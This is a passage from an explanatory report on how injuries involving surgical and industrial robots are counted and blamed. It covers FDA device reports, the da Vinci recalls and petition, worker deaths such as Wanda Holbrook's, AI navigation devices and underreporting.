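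The danger to patients probably did not triple. About 77% of the reports since 2021 record no symptoms or other effect on the patient, and the most common device problem is material that has split, torn or been cut. A switch from summary reports to individual ones doesn't explain the jump in reports either. If one summary had covered many events in 2024, the FDA would list more events than reports for that year, but it lists 12,872 of each.

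The jump may also have come from Intuitive filing a backlog of overdue reports, which would raise the count even if nothing had changed in the operating room. Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483* (2025), a vendor's summary of an FDA inspection that ended in November 2025, says Intuitive had failed to file device reports within the 30-day limit, but there is no public evidence that a backlog caused the jump.

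Some researchers avoid needing the number of procedures by giving each kind of problem as a share of all reports. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found that hardware failures made up 304 of 546 events reported during robotic hip replacements. Hardware failure may not be the most common problem in practice, because a surgeon notices at once when a robot arm stops working but may never learn that the robot cut the bone slightly too deep.

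### Who counts the operations

Researchers usually get the number of operations from Intuitive. Alemzadeh and colleagues took it from the company's annual reports and investor graphs. Intuitive published separate totals only for gynaecology, urology and general surgery, so the researchers counted nearly all the other operations as heart, chest, or head and neck surgery.

A small error in the operation counts for the large groups would therefore greatly change the death rate for the small one. From 2007 to 2013, the three large specialties had about 1,662,000 operations and the remainder had about 75,000. If the first figure was 2% too high and the overall total was right, another 33,000 operations would belong in the remainder, and its death rate would drop from 52 to 36 per 100,000 operations.

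Intuitive supplies the number of operations and also files most of the reports, so the rate of reports per operation depends largely on the company's own figures. A higher number of operations would make the company look more successful to investors and its robots look safer to surgeons, though there is no sign that Intuitive has inflated its totals, and a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors. The more ordinary problem is that investors want to know about worldwide growth, while safety researchers need the number of operations by country, model and type of surgery.

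Intuitive has much of this information. UroToday's *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (2025) describes a study that used the company's database to examine 1,835,192 operations performed worldwide in 2022 with the X and Xi. The researchers could count error alerts, abandoned procedures and switches to conventional surgery. Those figures are far more useful than an investor graph, but outsiders can't check them without access to the database.

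A government can count operations independently of the manufacturer. In *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, Rowe and Rowe (2026) used national hospital data, which showed that robotic bone and joint procedures increased from 20,876 in the 2022–23 financial year to 28,008 the following year. Reports about robots for joint replacement fell from 26 in 2023 to 16 in 2024, then rose to 48 in 2025. Rowe and Rowe did not calculate a trend in the rate because the hospital data covered only two years.

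The number of Australian reports will probably rise again whether or not the robots become less safe. Companies sent 137 of the 140 reports that Rowe and Rowe found for 2012 to 2025. In March 2026, Australia began requiring hospitals and other healthcare facilities to report as well, which should increase the share of events that get reported.

### Denominators for industrial robots

Factories have no equivalent to the count of surgical operations. The closest published figure is the number of robots, which the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, estimates for each country. But a robot endangers people only when they are within its reach, so the better denominator would be the hours workers spend there.

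Which robots look more dangerous can depend on whether injuries are counted per robot or per hour of exposure. Suppose a factory has ten fenced robots, and a worker enters each cell for half an hour a day to clear jams. It also has ten collaborative robots, each with a worker beside it for eight hours a day. The fenced robots account for 5 hours of exposure a day and the collaborative ones for 80. If the fenced robots injure two workers a year and the collaborative ones injure four, the collaborative robots have twice the injury rate per robot, but the fenced ones have eight times the rate per hour of exposure. A company buying robots needs the hourly rate more, yet nobody seems to publish hours of exposure for a whole industry.

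Ohio's robot-related compensation claims fell by about half between 2001 and 2020. Robots became more common in American factories over those years, so claims per robot at the insured workplaces probably fell by more than half.

Better guards and safer robots could explain the fall in claims, but so could changes in who files claims and who insures employers. Most of the claims were for minor injuries, so the total would fall sharply if workers stopped claiming for cuts and bruises. It would also fall if large manufacturers left the state insurer to insure themselves. One check is to compare robot claims with all other claims from the same employers. If both halved, the cause was probably not specific to robots.

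### What five reports can show

A report can reveal a new kind of failure even if nobody knows how often it happens. In March 2026, Intuitive recalled a type of reload, the staple cartridge for its da Vinci robot's stapler. The stapler should staple a blood vessel shut and then cut it. According to the FDA's *Surgical Stapler Reload Recall*, the robot sometimes indicated that it had finished firing when the staple line was incomplete. The cut vessel could then bleed, and the surgeon might have to switch to open surgery.

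Intuitive knew of one death and four serious injuries. It received the report of the death in December 2025 and the injury reports between January 2024 and January 2026, according to MedTech Dive. On 11 March 2026, it told hospitals to stop using the SureForm 30 Gray reloads. The FDA published an early alert a week later, and in May it announced that this was a Class I recall, its most serious type. The recall covered every serial number, and the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Intuitive Surgical 8 mm SureForm 30 Gray Reloads* (2026) listed the cause as still under investigation.

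The FDA received more than 62,000 reports about this type of device in 2024 and 2025, but five reports were enough for the recall. All five described the same dangerous failure, in which the robot gave the surgeon no warning. Intuitive said that suitable alternatives were available, so hospitals could stop using the reloads with little difficulty. The recall was therefore sensible even if the failures were rare, as the company said. Nobody outside the company could check that claim, because Intuitive did not say how many of the reloads surgeons had fired.

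Underreporting can still delay a recall like this. If it takes five reports to reveal a pattern, the pattern appears after five failures when every failure is reported, but only after about 20 when a quarter of them are.

Rowe and Rowe found a similar pattern in Australia. Eleven reports in early 2025 described the same fault in NAVIO/Cori, a handheld robotic system for knee replacement. The software failed to warn surgeons when a planned cut would notch the front of the thighbone. Such a notch makes a later fracture more likely. Only one report described an effect on the operation itself, a deep cut that the surgeon smoothed by hand. Reporters had filed the 11 cases under four types of failure, including "Mechanical Failure", so a count by type would have split them up. Rowe and Rowe recognised the pattern by reading the descriptions.

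### The petition to recall the da Vinci 5

In February 2026, a patient safety group called Harmed Americans for Reform in Medical-Device Safety asked the FDA to seek a Class I recall of Intuitive's newest robot, the da Vinci 5. *Citizen Petition* (Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon, 2026) argues that the robot handles power failures and fluctuations badly. The surgeon can lose the picture and control of the instruments while they are still inside the patient. The pump that keeps the abdomen inflated uses the same power supply, so the surgeon's working space can collapse at the same time.

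The petitioners' evidence includes a letter that Intuitive sent to customers in December 2024. By their account, Intuitive acknowledged in the letter that power fluctuations could repeatedly interrupt the system and damage its circuit boards. The company advised hospitals to take precautions such as unplugging the equipment daily or installing a backup power supply. The petitioners object that this leaves hospitals to compensate for a design weakness.

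The rest of their evidence comes from MAUDE:

1. A keyword search for power problems with da Vinci robots produced 2,435 reports.
2. The FDA had received 928 of these since the start of 2025.
3. Fifty of those carried the da Vinci 5's clearance number.
4. After reading the 50, the petitioners judged that at least 17 and possibly 35 concerned the problem.

The figure of 2,435 means little because one of the search terms, "energy output problem", probably brought in many reports of faults in the current that instruments use to cut and seal tissue. The FDA lists that code on 1,505 reports about this type of device since 2021, compared with 264 for "power problem" and 103 for "unexpected shutdown". The final figure is more relevant, but its upper limit is twice its lower limit. It could also be too low, because some reports have no clearance number or the wrong one.

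Some of the 15 reports quoted in the petition are alarming. One surgeon was removing lymph nodes near large blood vessels in the chest when the screens went black and the robot's arms froze. In another, the team could not finish the operation with a second robot and had to send the patient to a different hospital. None of the 15 describes a death, and several say that nobody was hurt. About half mention a loss of power. The others describe a robot that shut down, lost its connection or had a faulty pump, but they don't mention an outage, so those failures may have had other causes.

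In January, before the petition, Intuitive published its *Clarification Regarding December 2024 Customer Communication* (2026). The company said that the power problems came from outside the robot, that the letter repeated existing instructions, and that the system worked as intended with a stable power supply. It had also updated the software. It said that surgeons had performed more than 36,000 procedures since the latest update, with "zero related complaints".

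That result is encouraging but not decisive. Suppose surgeons performed 300,000 operations with the da Vinci 5 in 2025 (an invented figure), and 17 to 35 of them led to relevant reports. At the same rate, 36,000 operations would produce about two to four. The probability of seeing none by chance would be about 14% if two were expected and about 2% if four were expected.

Intuitive also decided which complaints were related. The petition cites a report from 8 December 2025 in which the robot showed errors after a power outage and the surgeon finished the operation without the robot. Either the update came later, the hospital had not installed it, or Intuitive did not count the case.

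The petitioners don't calculate a rate. To show how many patients are at risk, they cite about 2.7 million da Vinci operations in 2024, but that figure includes every model. They also quote a company web page that gives a total of 12 million procedures with Intuitive's robots, although Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026) had announced a much higher total twelve days earlier. Intuitive placed 870 da Vinci 5 robots in hospitals in 2025, up from 362 in 2024, so power-related reports should have increased even if each robot was no more likely to fail.

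The FDA does not seem to have published a reply. Its list of recalls for this type of device, which runs to July 2026, contains one Class I recall of an Intuitive product. That recall appears to be the one for stapler reloads, because the posting dates match, so the FDA had apparently not classified any da Vinci 5 recall as Class I by then.

The reports in the petition justify an investigation, but they do not show that a Class I recall is warranted. A Class I recall requires a "reasonable probability" of serious harm or death, while a Class II recall covers cases in which that probability is remote. Seventeen reports could fit either class, depending on how many operations were performed and what fraction of incidents was reported. The stapler reloads were an easier case because a patient had died and hospitals could switch to another product. Withdrawing every da Vinci 5 would force hospitals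 to postpone operations or perform them another way, which has its own risks.

Knowing how often a da Vinci 5 loses power during an operation, and how long it takes to restart, would help to settle the question. The petitioners could only estimate the restart time, at between 2 and 30 minutes. Intuitive may be able to work out both figures from its own records, but it does not seem to have published either.

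## Disputes over what caused the injury

The petitioners seeking a recall of the da Vinci 5 could not determine how many of the reports they read involved power problems, because a report can describe a black screen and a frozen arm without establishing what caused them. Many injury reports also leave the cause unclear, and manufacturers, hospitals, employers and lawyers offer different explanations.

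### Four questions in one

People who argue about the cause of a robot injury are often answering different questions:

1. Was the robot present?
2. Did it malfunction?
3. Did it contribute to the injury?
4. Who is to blame?

A robot can malfunction without contributing to an injury, as when a surgical robot's camera fails, a nurse replaces it, and the patient later gets an unrelated infection. It can also contribute without malfunctioning, as when an industrial robot arm follows its program and crushes a worker who has stepped into its path. In that case, the worker, the employer, the company that designed the robot's work cell, or all of them could be to blame.

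The later questions are also harder to answer. The figures in this table are invented, for 100 injuries in operations that used a robot.

| Question | What it takes to answer | Injuries with the answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Was the robot present? | A record of the operation | 100 |
| Did it malfunction? | Error logs or an examination of the device | 30 |
| May it have contributed? | Medical or engineering judgement | 60 |
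| Is the robot or its maker to blame? | An investigation, sometimes a trial | 10 |

The regulator would receive 100 reports if the law required one whenever a robot was present, but only 10 if people filed just when they thought the robot was to blame, even with nobody meaning to hide anything.

Neither of the main US rules makes reporting depend on blame. For an injury, OSHA's rule requires no answer to any of the four questions, and the FDA's requires an answer only to the third, where it is enough that the device "may have" contributed.

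The person deciding whether to report an injury can easily start by deciding who was to blame. A surgeon who tears a patient's bowel with a working robot may consider the tear her own mistake and see nothing to report about the device, although the FDA's rule covers user error. Fear of a lawsuit can also lead her to that conclusion. People can also disagree in good faith. Graefe and colleagues noted that one observer might report a software malfunction in a hip surgery robot as an adverse event while another might not.

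### The causes given for surgical injuries

Alemzadeh and colleagues read the descriptions of 86 deaths and 410 injuries reported before 2013 and sorted them by the cause each reporter gave.

| Cause given | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Device malfunction | None listed | 254 (62%) |
| Inherent risks of surgery, or the patient's history | 53 (62%) | 16 (4%) |
| Mistake by the surgeon or staff | 6 (7%) | 29 (7%) |
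| Poor positioning of the patient | None listed | 17 (4%) |
| Burns near the incisions, stray current, or shocks to the surgeon | None listed | 17 (4%) |
| No usable information | 27 (31%) | 77 (19%) |

Reporters attributed 43 of the deaths, or half, to the inherent risks of surgery and another 10 to the patient's history. Taken literally, the table means robots malfunctioned in most of the injuries and none of the deaths.

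Timing probably explains part of the contrast. At least 64 of the 86 patients died after the operation, many of them from infection or heavy bleeding. By then the hospital may have cleaned the instruments and used them on someone else, so a link to the robot would be hard to find. An instrument that breaks and cuts the patient during the operation is much easier to link to the injury. Fifteen patients died during the operation, five of them from accidental cuts or punctures. A surgeon's slip, a poor image, or an instrument that moved too far could cause such a cut.

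The absence of malfunctions among the deaths is also uncertain. Some of the 27 reports without usable information could involve malfunctions. In a separate count that runs to the end of 2013, Alemzadeh and colleagues found five death reports that described a malfunction, including two in which instruments operated unexpectedly. Some of the five may date from 2013, and in others the reporter may have mentioned a malfunction without believing it caused the death.

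The 62% for injuries is a share of reported injuries, which can be very different from the share of all injuries. Alemzadeh and colleagues warned that events caused by human error are less likely to reach MAUDE. Suppose malfunctions cause 100 injuries and surgeons' mistakes cause 400, and the FDA receives reports of 60% of the first group but only 5% of the second. Malfunctions would then account for 60 of the 80 reports, or 75%, but only 20% of the injuries.

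A smaller study of da Vinci reports, by Manoucheri and colleagues, gives a very different picture. It covered 50 injuries and deaths in gynaecology from 2006 to 2012. According to Alemzadeh and colleagues, who summarised it, 65% of the injuries were not directly related to the use of the robot, 21% were related to operator error, and 14% were due to technical failures. (These percentages do not give whole numbers out of 50, so they probably apply to a subset, such as the patients who survived.)

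The two studies may disagree because gynaecology differs from other surgery, or because 50 events is a small sample. But they also seem to have measured different things. The 62% is the share of injuries that involved a malfunction, while the 14% is the share caused by one. If a cable snaps and the patient bleeds from a vessel the instrument never touched, the injury counts toward the 62% but not the 14%. Critics and defenders of the robot could therefore cite different figures and both be accurate.

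Companies filed almost all of the reports, so nearly all of these explanations are theirs. A manufacturer that the patient's family might sue has an interest in attributing a death to the risks of surgery. It had at most a representative in the room, so it relies on the hospital's account, and the hospital has an interest in blaming the machine. Manufacturers reported many malfunctions, so they did not routinely deny them, but "inherent risk" in a MAUDE report is still usually the manufacturer's opinion.

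Keenan and colleagues reviewed 61 American malpractice cases over robotic surgery and concluded that most claims concerned human error, not device malfunction. Negligent surgery was the most common allegation, at 82%. Malpractice suits allege professional negligence, while MAUDE reports concern devices, so the choice of source largely determines whether surgeons or robots appear responsible. Neither source can settle how often each is responsible.

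Some of the cases show how blame can be divided. In one, a patient died of sepsis after a robotic hysterectomy because nobody noticed a leak in her bowel. The surgeon bore 40% of the fault, a staffing agency 40% and the hospital 20%. MAUDE has no way to record how fault is divided.

### A failed component and a surgeon's decision

MAUDE report 2240665 concerns a robotic operation in the chest. Alemzadeh and colleagues used it to show that an injury often has several causes, which in this case appear to have combined as follows:

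1. An electronic component in the robot failed.
2. The robot went into a "non-recoverable" error, the kind that the team cannot clear by restarting it.
3. The team had not had adequate training or instructions for dealing with such an error.
4. The surgeon continued with the camera operated by hand, instead of switching to a conventional technique.
5. The operation became very long, and the carbon dioxide that kept the surgeon's working space open was lost.
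6. The patient suffered an injury.

An engineer could reasonably call this a component failure, and a training manager could call it a training failure. The surgeon's decision is the hardest part to judge, because Alemzadeh and colleagues described it only as "possibly" ineffective and switching to open surgery has its own risks.

Their table of causes cannot represent a case like this. Its injury categories add up to exactly 410, so each report seems to have been counted under only one. This one would presumably count as a device malfunction, and the totals would leave out the training and the decision to continue.

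Human error can also look like a machine fault. Alemzadeh and colleagues listed common mistakes, including incorrect cable connections, wrong settings for the current that cuts and seals tissue, and inadequate checks before the operation. If a nurse connects a cable badly and the picture disappears, the surgeon sees a malfunction. The hospital may report a malfunction, and the manufacturer may later examine the robot and find nothing wrong.

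### The duties of maker, hospital and surgeon

In September 2008, Fred Taylor had his prostate removed with a da Vinci robot at Harrison Medical Center in Washington State. His surgeon had done at least 80 open operations of this kind but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Taylor's was the first robotic operation he did unsupervised.

Intuitive advised new users to begin with simple cases, choosing patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous surgery in the lower abdomen. It also told surgeons to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had already had three lower abdominal operations. The surgeon did not use the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight. During the operation, Taylor's rectum tore. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and died about four years later. A doctor testified that the complications had hastened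 his death.

Taylor sued the surgeon, the hospital and Intuitive, and his widow continued the case. The surgeon and the hospital settled. Before the trial, the judge dismissed every claim against Intuitive except the one over its warnings, so the jury did not have to decide whether the robot was defective. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon.

The state's Supreme Court threw out that verdict in 2017 because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Owens (2017), in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, wrote the majority opinion, which distinguishes three sets of duties:

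- **The manufacturer** must warn the surgeon, and must separately warn the hospital that buys the robot.
- **The hospital** must make sure that surgeons are competent before it lets them use the robot.
- **The surgeon** must know the product's risks, use independent judgement about the patient, and pass on the warnings that the patient needs.

Intuitive had argued that warning the surgeon was enough. Courts generally accept this argument when a manufacturer is accused of failing to warn a patient, because the doctor stands between them. Owens replied that a surgeon does not stand between the manufacturer and the hospital in the same way. A hospital needs to know the risks to decide sensibly how much supervised practice to require. Harrison let surgeons operate alone after two supervised procedures, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons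 need 150 to 250 procedures to become confident with the robot.

The ruling made it easier to hold Intuitive liable but did not find it to blame. The court held that a manufacturer can be liable for inadequate warnings even if it was not negligent. But it also said a jury could consider whether the surgeon's negligence, after such specific warnings, was a new cause that relieved Intuitive of liability. The court sent the case back for another trial.

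In a dissent, Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but thought only the hospital could sue over it. Taylor's widow had already settled with the hospital and, in Madsen's view, was trying to recover damages from Intuitive for the hospital's failure. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the decision a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the law.

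Madsen's objection has some merit as an argument about who should pay, but it matters much less to someone trying to prevent the next injury. That person would want to know about the warnings, the hospital's two-operation requirement and the choice of patient. A report that gave the cause only as "surgeon's mistake" could be accurate and still omit the warnings and the two-operation requirement.

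### Deaths during maintenance

Of the 41 industrial robot deaths that Layne found, 24 involved maintenance. The descriptions specified the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance was mentioned in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, though the later descriptions were also more detailed.

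One view is that these deaths happen because someone failed to cut the robot's power. In a procedure called *lockout*, a worker switches a machine off and attaches a lock so that nobody can restart it. Layne recommends complete shutdown and lockout for non-routine work, and also recommends respecting the guarded area around the robot.

The employer may be more responsible than the worker for an injury. The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023) describes a death at Ajin USA in Alabama, where a robot suddenly restarted. OSHA cited the company for 51 safety violations. A judge upheld most of the citations, and the company had to pay more than $1.3 million, more than six years after the worker's death. But the citations were about the employer's conduct, so the penalty doesn't show whether a better-designed robot cell would have saved her.

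The opposing view is that jams and dirty sensors are a normal part of production, and designers should expect people to go in and deal with them. If every entry means stopping the line, workers will be tempted to take shortcuts. A worker may also have to stand close to a robot while the power is on to program it or guide it out of a jam.

A death in July 1984 supports parts of both views. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin investigated it for NIOSH and described it in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986). The victim operated a robot that took metal castings out of a machine, cooled them in a tank and put them into a press. He had finished a week-long course on the robot less than three weeks earlier, and the instructors had warned him never to come within its reach while it was running. Colleagues had seen him do so before. This time he went in with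 an air hose, perhaps to clear scrap from the floor, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole.

Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the major factor "may have been the victim's behavior". But their own description of the site contains a good deal of evidence against the design:

- The safety rail had gaps of 32 and 19 inches at its ends, wide enough to walk through.
- The company had installed the pole as a safety device, to stop the arm if it moved erratically. It created the pinch point that killed him.
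- Neither the victim nor the managers had recognised that danger.
- The robot stalled when it hit him but kept pressing on his chest. One American manufacturer had already developed a system that reversed a robot after a collision.

He had been trained not to go in, but the training could not have covered a danger that nobody at the company had noticed. He may have thought he only had to avoid the arm in front of him. Sanderson and colleagues recommended that companies fence in the whole work area and stop using such poles. The employer replaced the rails with a fence that covered the gaps, changing the design even though the report had put the worker's behaviour first.

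They also found that the victims in this case and in four earlier deaths in Japan were all experienced workers who had gone in to fix what they saw as a problem. If skilled people keep breaking the same rule for the same reason, more training seems unlikely to be enough.

### The death of Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook was a maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches. In July 2015, she died on an assembly line that a company called Prodomax had built from another company's robots. The line had six zones separated by walls that could rise and fall. The federal judge in the case, Jarbou (2021), in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, described what probably happened:

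1. A robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 to collect a hitch. The hitch was out of position, and the robot stopped with its arm across the wall.
2. Holbrook entered zone 150, which had shut down. The wall could not rise because the robot was lying across it.
3. She climbed over the wall into zone 140 to guide the robot out with its handheld controller.
4. After she had moved it, the sensors in zone 140 seem to have wrongly detected an empty space. A part that shifted by four millimetres could cause this error.
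5. A second robot came in from zone 130, on the other side, to fill the space with a new hitch. It crushed her head.

Holbrook should have left zone 150, walked to the door of zone 140, pressed a button and waited for a green light. This would have switched off zone 140 and raised the wall that separated it from zone 130. She should also have locked the door open. Nobody knows why she did not follow the procedure.

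Holbrook's mistake was therefore clear, and so was a possible way to improve the design. Opening a door stopped only the zone behind it. Within hours of her death, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any door would stop all the zones involved in the accident. With that program, she would have been safe as soon as she opened the first door, even if she then climbed the wall. The change needed no new equipment, but every small repair now stops more of the line.

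The people and companies involved met with very different outcomes:

| Party | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Ventra, the employer | A $7,000 fine for failing to use lockout, and $125,000 in workers' compensation |
| A robot manufacturer | Dismissed in 2019, because none of its robots was near the accident |
| FANUC, which made the robots that Prodomax used | Dismissed by agreement in June 2021 |
| Flex-N-Gate, an affiliate of the employer | Dismissed in September 2021, because it had neither made nor sold the line |
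| Prodomax, which designed and built the line | Had to keep defending the claim that its design was defective |

The robot maker dismissed from the lawsuit in 2019 won on the first of the four questions. One of its engineers inspected the site and swore that the company's machines had not been near the accident, according to Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019). This was so easy to establish that the judge decided the point before the two sides began exchanging evidence.

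Food Manufacturing's *Widower sues equipment manufacturers* reported that investigators had fined Ventra in January 2016 over the missing lockout. In April, Ventra stopped paying compensation to Holbrook's husband on the grounds that she had been acting outside the scope of her job, according to an earlier opinion by Jarbou in the same case, from November 2020. The husband filed a complaint, and the company settled. Workers' compensation is supposed to make fault irrelevant, but Ventra still used Holbrook's mistake as a reason to stop paying.

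Prodomax also relied on her mistake. Michigan law protects a manufacturer from claims over misuse of its product, unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Alexander and Stegmaier (2021), lawyers who write from the industry's side, explain that the judge found the misuse foreseeable mainly because the walls were easy to climb when lowered. Prodomax had installed walls that could rise, partly to make climbing harder, so it had evidently expected people to try. The judge allowed the claim to continue but did not decide whether the design was defective.

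The judge treated the line's program as part of a product, and Alexander and Stegmaier worry that plaintiffs will use the ease of changing software as evidence that a software company should have changed it sooner. That could make companies reluctant to fix a program quickly after an accident. But the ease of changing the program didn't make Prodomax's line any more dangerous, and it made the next technician much safer.

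An employer could have described this death accurately by saying only that a technician entered a robot zone without following lockout procedures. That report would omit the sensors that misread the fixture, the wall that could not rise, and the program that stopped only one zone, so another factory with the same kind of line would learn only that its workers should follow the rules.

### When the device contains AI

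After Holbrook's death, investigators could establish exactly what the program did when a door opened. Investigators may not be able to do this for a device that uses machine learning. They also have a fifth question to answer, which is whether the AI contributed to the injury, because a device can contribute without its AI being involved.

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events afterwards. At least ten people were injured between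 late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the reports about them allege that the system misinformed the surgeon about where the instruments were. Two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

The increase is large, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the injuries. Reuters doesn't report how many operations were done with the system in either period, and surgeons may have used it more. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points. Any navigation system shows the position of an instrument, so TruDi presumably did this before 2021 too. The errors could have come from the new software, the older tracking system, or an interaction between them.

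Both stroke patients sued. One, Erin Ralph, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Her lawyer told the judge that, according to the surgeon's own records, he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. If so, the screen may have shown the wrong position, as Ralph claims, or the surgeon may have lost track of his position while the screen was correct. A court order keeps the records from the public. The other patient alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either suit. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it.

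Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any injury. The first statement is fair but somewhat understated, since many of the reports allege an error by the system. The second is less reassuring than it sounds, because Integra did not point to any independent examination of the data from each operation showing that the displayed positions were correct.

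A wrong output is harder to investigate than a broken part. A broken da Vinci instrument leaves pieces to examine, and the robot produces an error code when it detects a fault. But a wrong position on a screen looks just like a correct one, so the surgeon will notice only if something else contradicts it. Afterwards, nobody can check what the screen showed unless the system saved it.

Some errors cannot be recognised in a single patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been correct, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. But each of the 70 healthy patients, seen alone, could be one of the expected one in five, so no doctor has a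 malfunction to report. The same applies to a device that makes more errors for one age group or ethnic group than for another.

Doctors may also respond to a poor tool by ignoring it. In another example from Babic and colleagues, software meant to help sort patients by urgency is so unhelpful that the staff stop using it. They have no reason to tell the manufacturer, so the FDA never learns of the problem.

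Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues collected for 2010 to 2023. Most concerned either a machine that identifies microbes or a blood glucose monitor. The researchers often could not tell whether a misidentified microbe had put a patient in danger, or whether the AI was responsible. Many of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were mistakes by users, including one who had used expired test strips. The reports also lack facts that would help establish a cause. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on devices in general.

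Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices that the FDA lists as using AI. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The share may be low because the AI is seldom at fault, or because the people filing reports can seldom tell when it is.

Recalls suggest that adverse event reports miss some problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined AI devices that the FDA had cleared up to July 2023 and found reported adverse events for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. At least a few devices must therefore have been recalled without any reported adverse event. Both shares were lower than those for comparable devices without AI, which could mean that AI devices are safer or that their failures are harder to see.

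Other manufacturers have disputed reports about their AI. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data and had told the FDA that some involved "user confusion". It said that no patients were harmed, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Another report said that Sonio Detect, which analyses fetal ultrasound images, mislabelled body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate any safety issue.

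Medtronic's answer may be right about the algorithm, but it matters less to a cardiologist than to the algorithm's engineers. If the monitor detects a dangerous pause and the display fails to show it, the doctor still misses the pause. An investigator needs to know which part failed, but the person reporting the event doesn't need to know and often has no way to tell.

Babic and colleagues suggest that an independent investigation should come before any report of a serious injury or death, to establish whether the device or its AI was involved. This would have kept the two deaths wrongly attributed to the glucose monitor out of the database. But it would also delay every report until investigators had answered the hardest questions, and it could keep out injuries like Ralph's for years while the parties dispute the cause in court. A manufacturer can already file a report with the FDA first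 and correct it after investigating. That order leaves some mistaken reports in the database for a while, but it lets other surgeons learn of a possible danger before anyone has proved it.

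## Why people who know of an injury do not report it

A manufacturer can report an injury before investigating it, but only if someone tells the manufacturer that it happened. Usually several people could, but they know different things and have different reasons to stay silent.

| Who | What they know | What they gain by reporting | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured worker | What happened, and sometimes why | Treatment, compensation, a safer machine | Discipline, a drug test, a lost bonus |
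| Injured patient | That something went wrong, but rarely what | Little, unless they sue | Little |
| Surgeon, nurse or co-worker | What happened in the room | Little, unless someone acts on the report | Blame, or conflict with a superior |
| Hospital or employer | What its staff say | No penalty for silence | Inspections, lawsuits, higher insurance costs |
| Manufacturer | What hospitals, technicians and lawyers pass on | No penalty for silence | Recalls, lawsuits, a lower share price |

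*Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a systematic review of 30 studies on medical devices and other health technologies, found that the obstacles to reporting included fear of punishment and uncertainty about what to report. Someone who doesn't report an injury may therefore not be trying to hide it. Training can reduce the uncertainty, but it does little for people who expect to lose their jobs.

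### Workers and patients

A worker can hide a sprained wrist from her employer but not a crushed hand. In a 2009 GAO survey, 67% of occupational health practitioners said they had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury or illness. The same share knew of workplaces that required a drug test after a reported injury, even without evidence of drug use.

Half the practitioners knew of programmes that reward workers when their workplace records few injuries. If a worker reports a sprain, her colleagues may lose a prize. Most (72%) thought these programmes encouraged people to work safely, but more than three-quarters thought workers sometimes didn't report injuries because of them. If recorded injuries fall after a factory starts such a programme, the records alone can't show whether workers were hurt less often or reported fewer of their injuries.

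OSHA inspectors found similar fears when they interviewed workers between 2009 and 2012. Fagan and Hodgson (2017), in *Under-recording of work-related injuries and illnesses*, reported that nearly half of the inspected facilities had violated record-keeping rules. According to the interviews, the main causes of underreporting were fear of reprisal and employers' disciplinary programmes. Inspectors later found that medical policies at some poultry plants also discouraged reporting.

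OSHA aimed the inspections at workplaces with suspiciously low injury rates in dangerous industries, so "close to half" is not an estimate for all employers. Some of the violations were incorrect entries rather than missing ones. But Fagan and Hodgson concluded that the lower a workplace's reported injury rate, the more likely it was to be leaving injuries out. A factory may therefore have no recorded robot injuries because its guards are excellent or because its workers are afraid to report injuries.

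Patients have less to fear from reporting an injury, but they also know less about what happened. A patient who was under anaesthetic when an instrument burned her bowel depends on the surgeon to tell her about it. If she sued, the manufacturer would have learned of the injury, but the FDA may have received only one line about it in a litigation summary.

### Surgeons and nurses

Surgeons see much more than patients do, but many rarely file reports. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (Anderson, Stephens and colleagues, 2024) surveyed general surgeons and urologists at the University of Kentucky about their hospital's incident reporting system. Only 7 of 24 senior surgeons had filed a report in the previous year, compared with 6 of the 13 trainees who answered the question.

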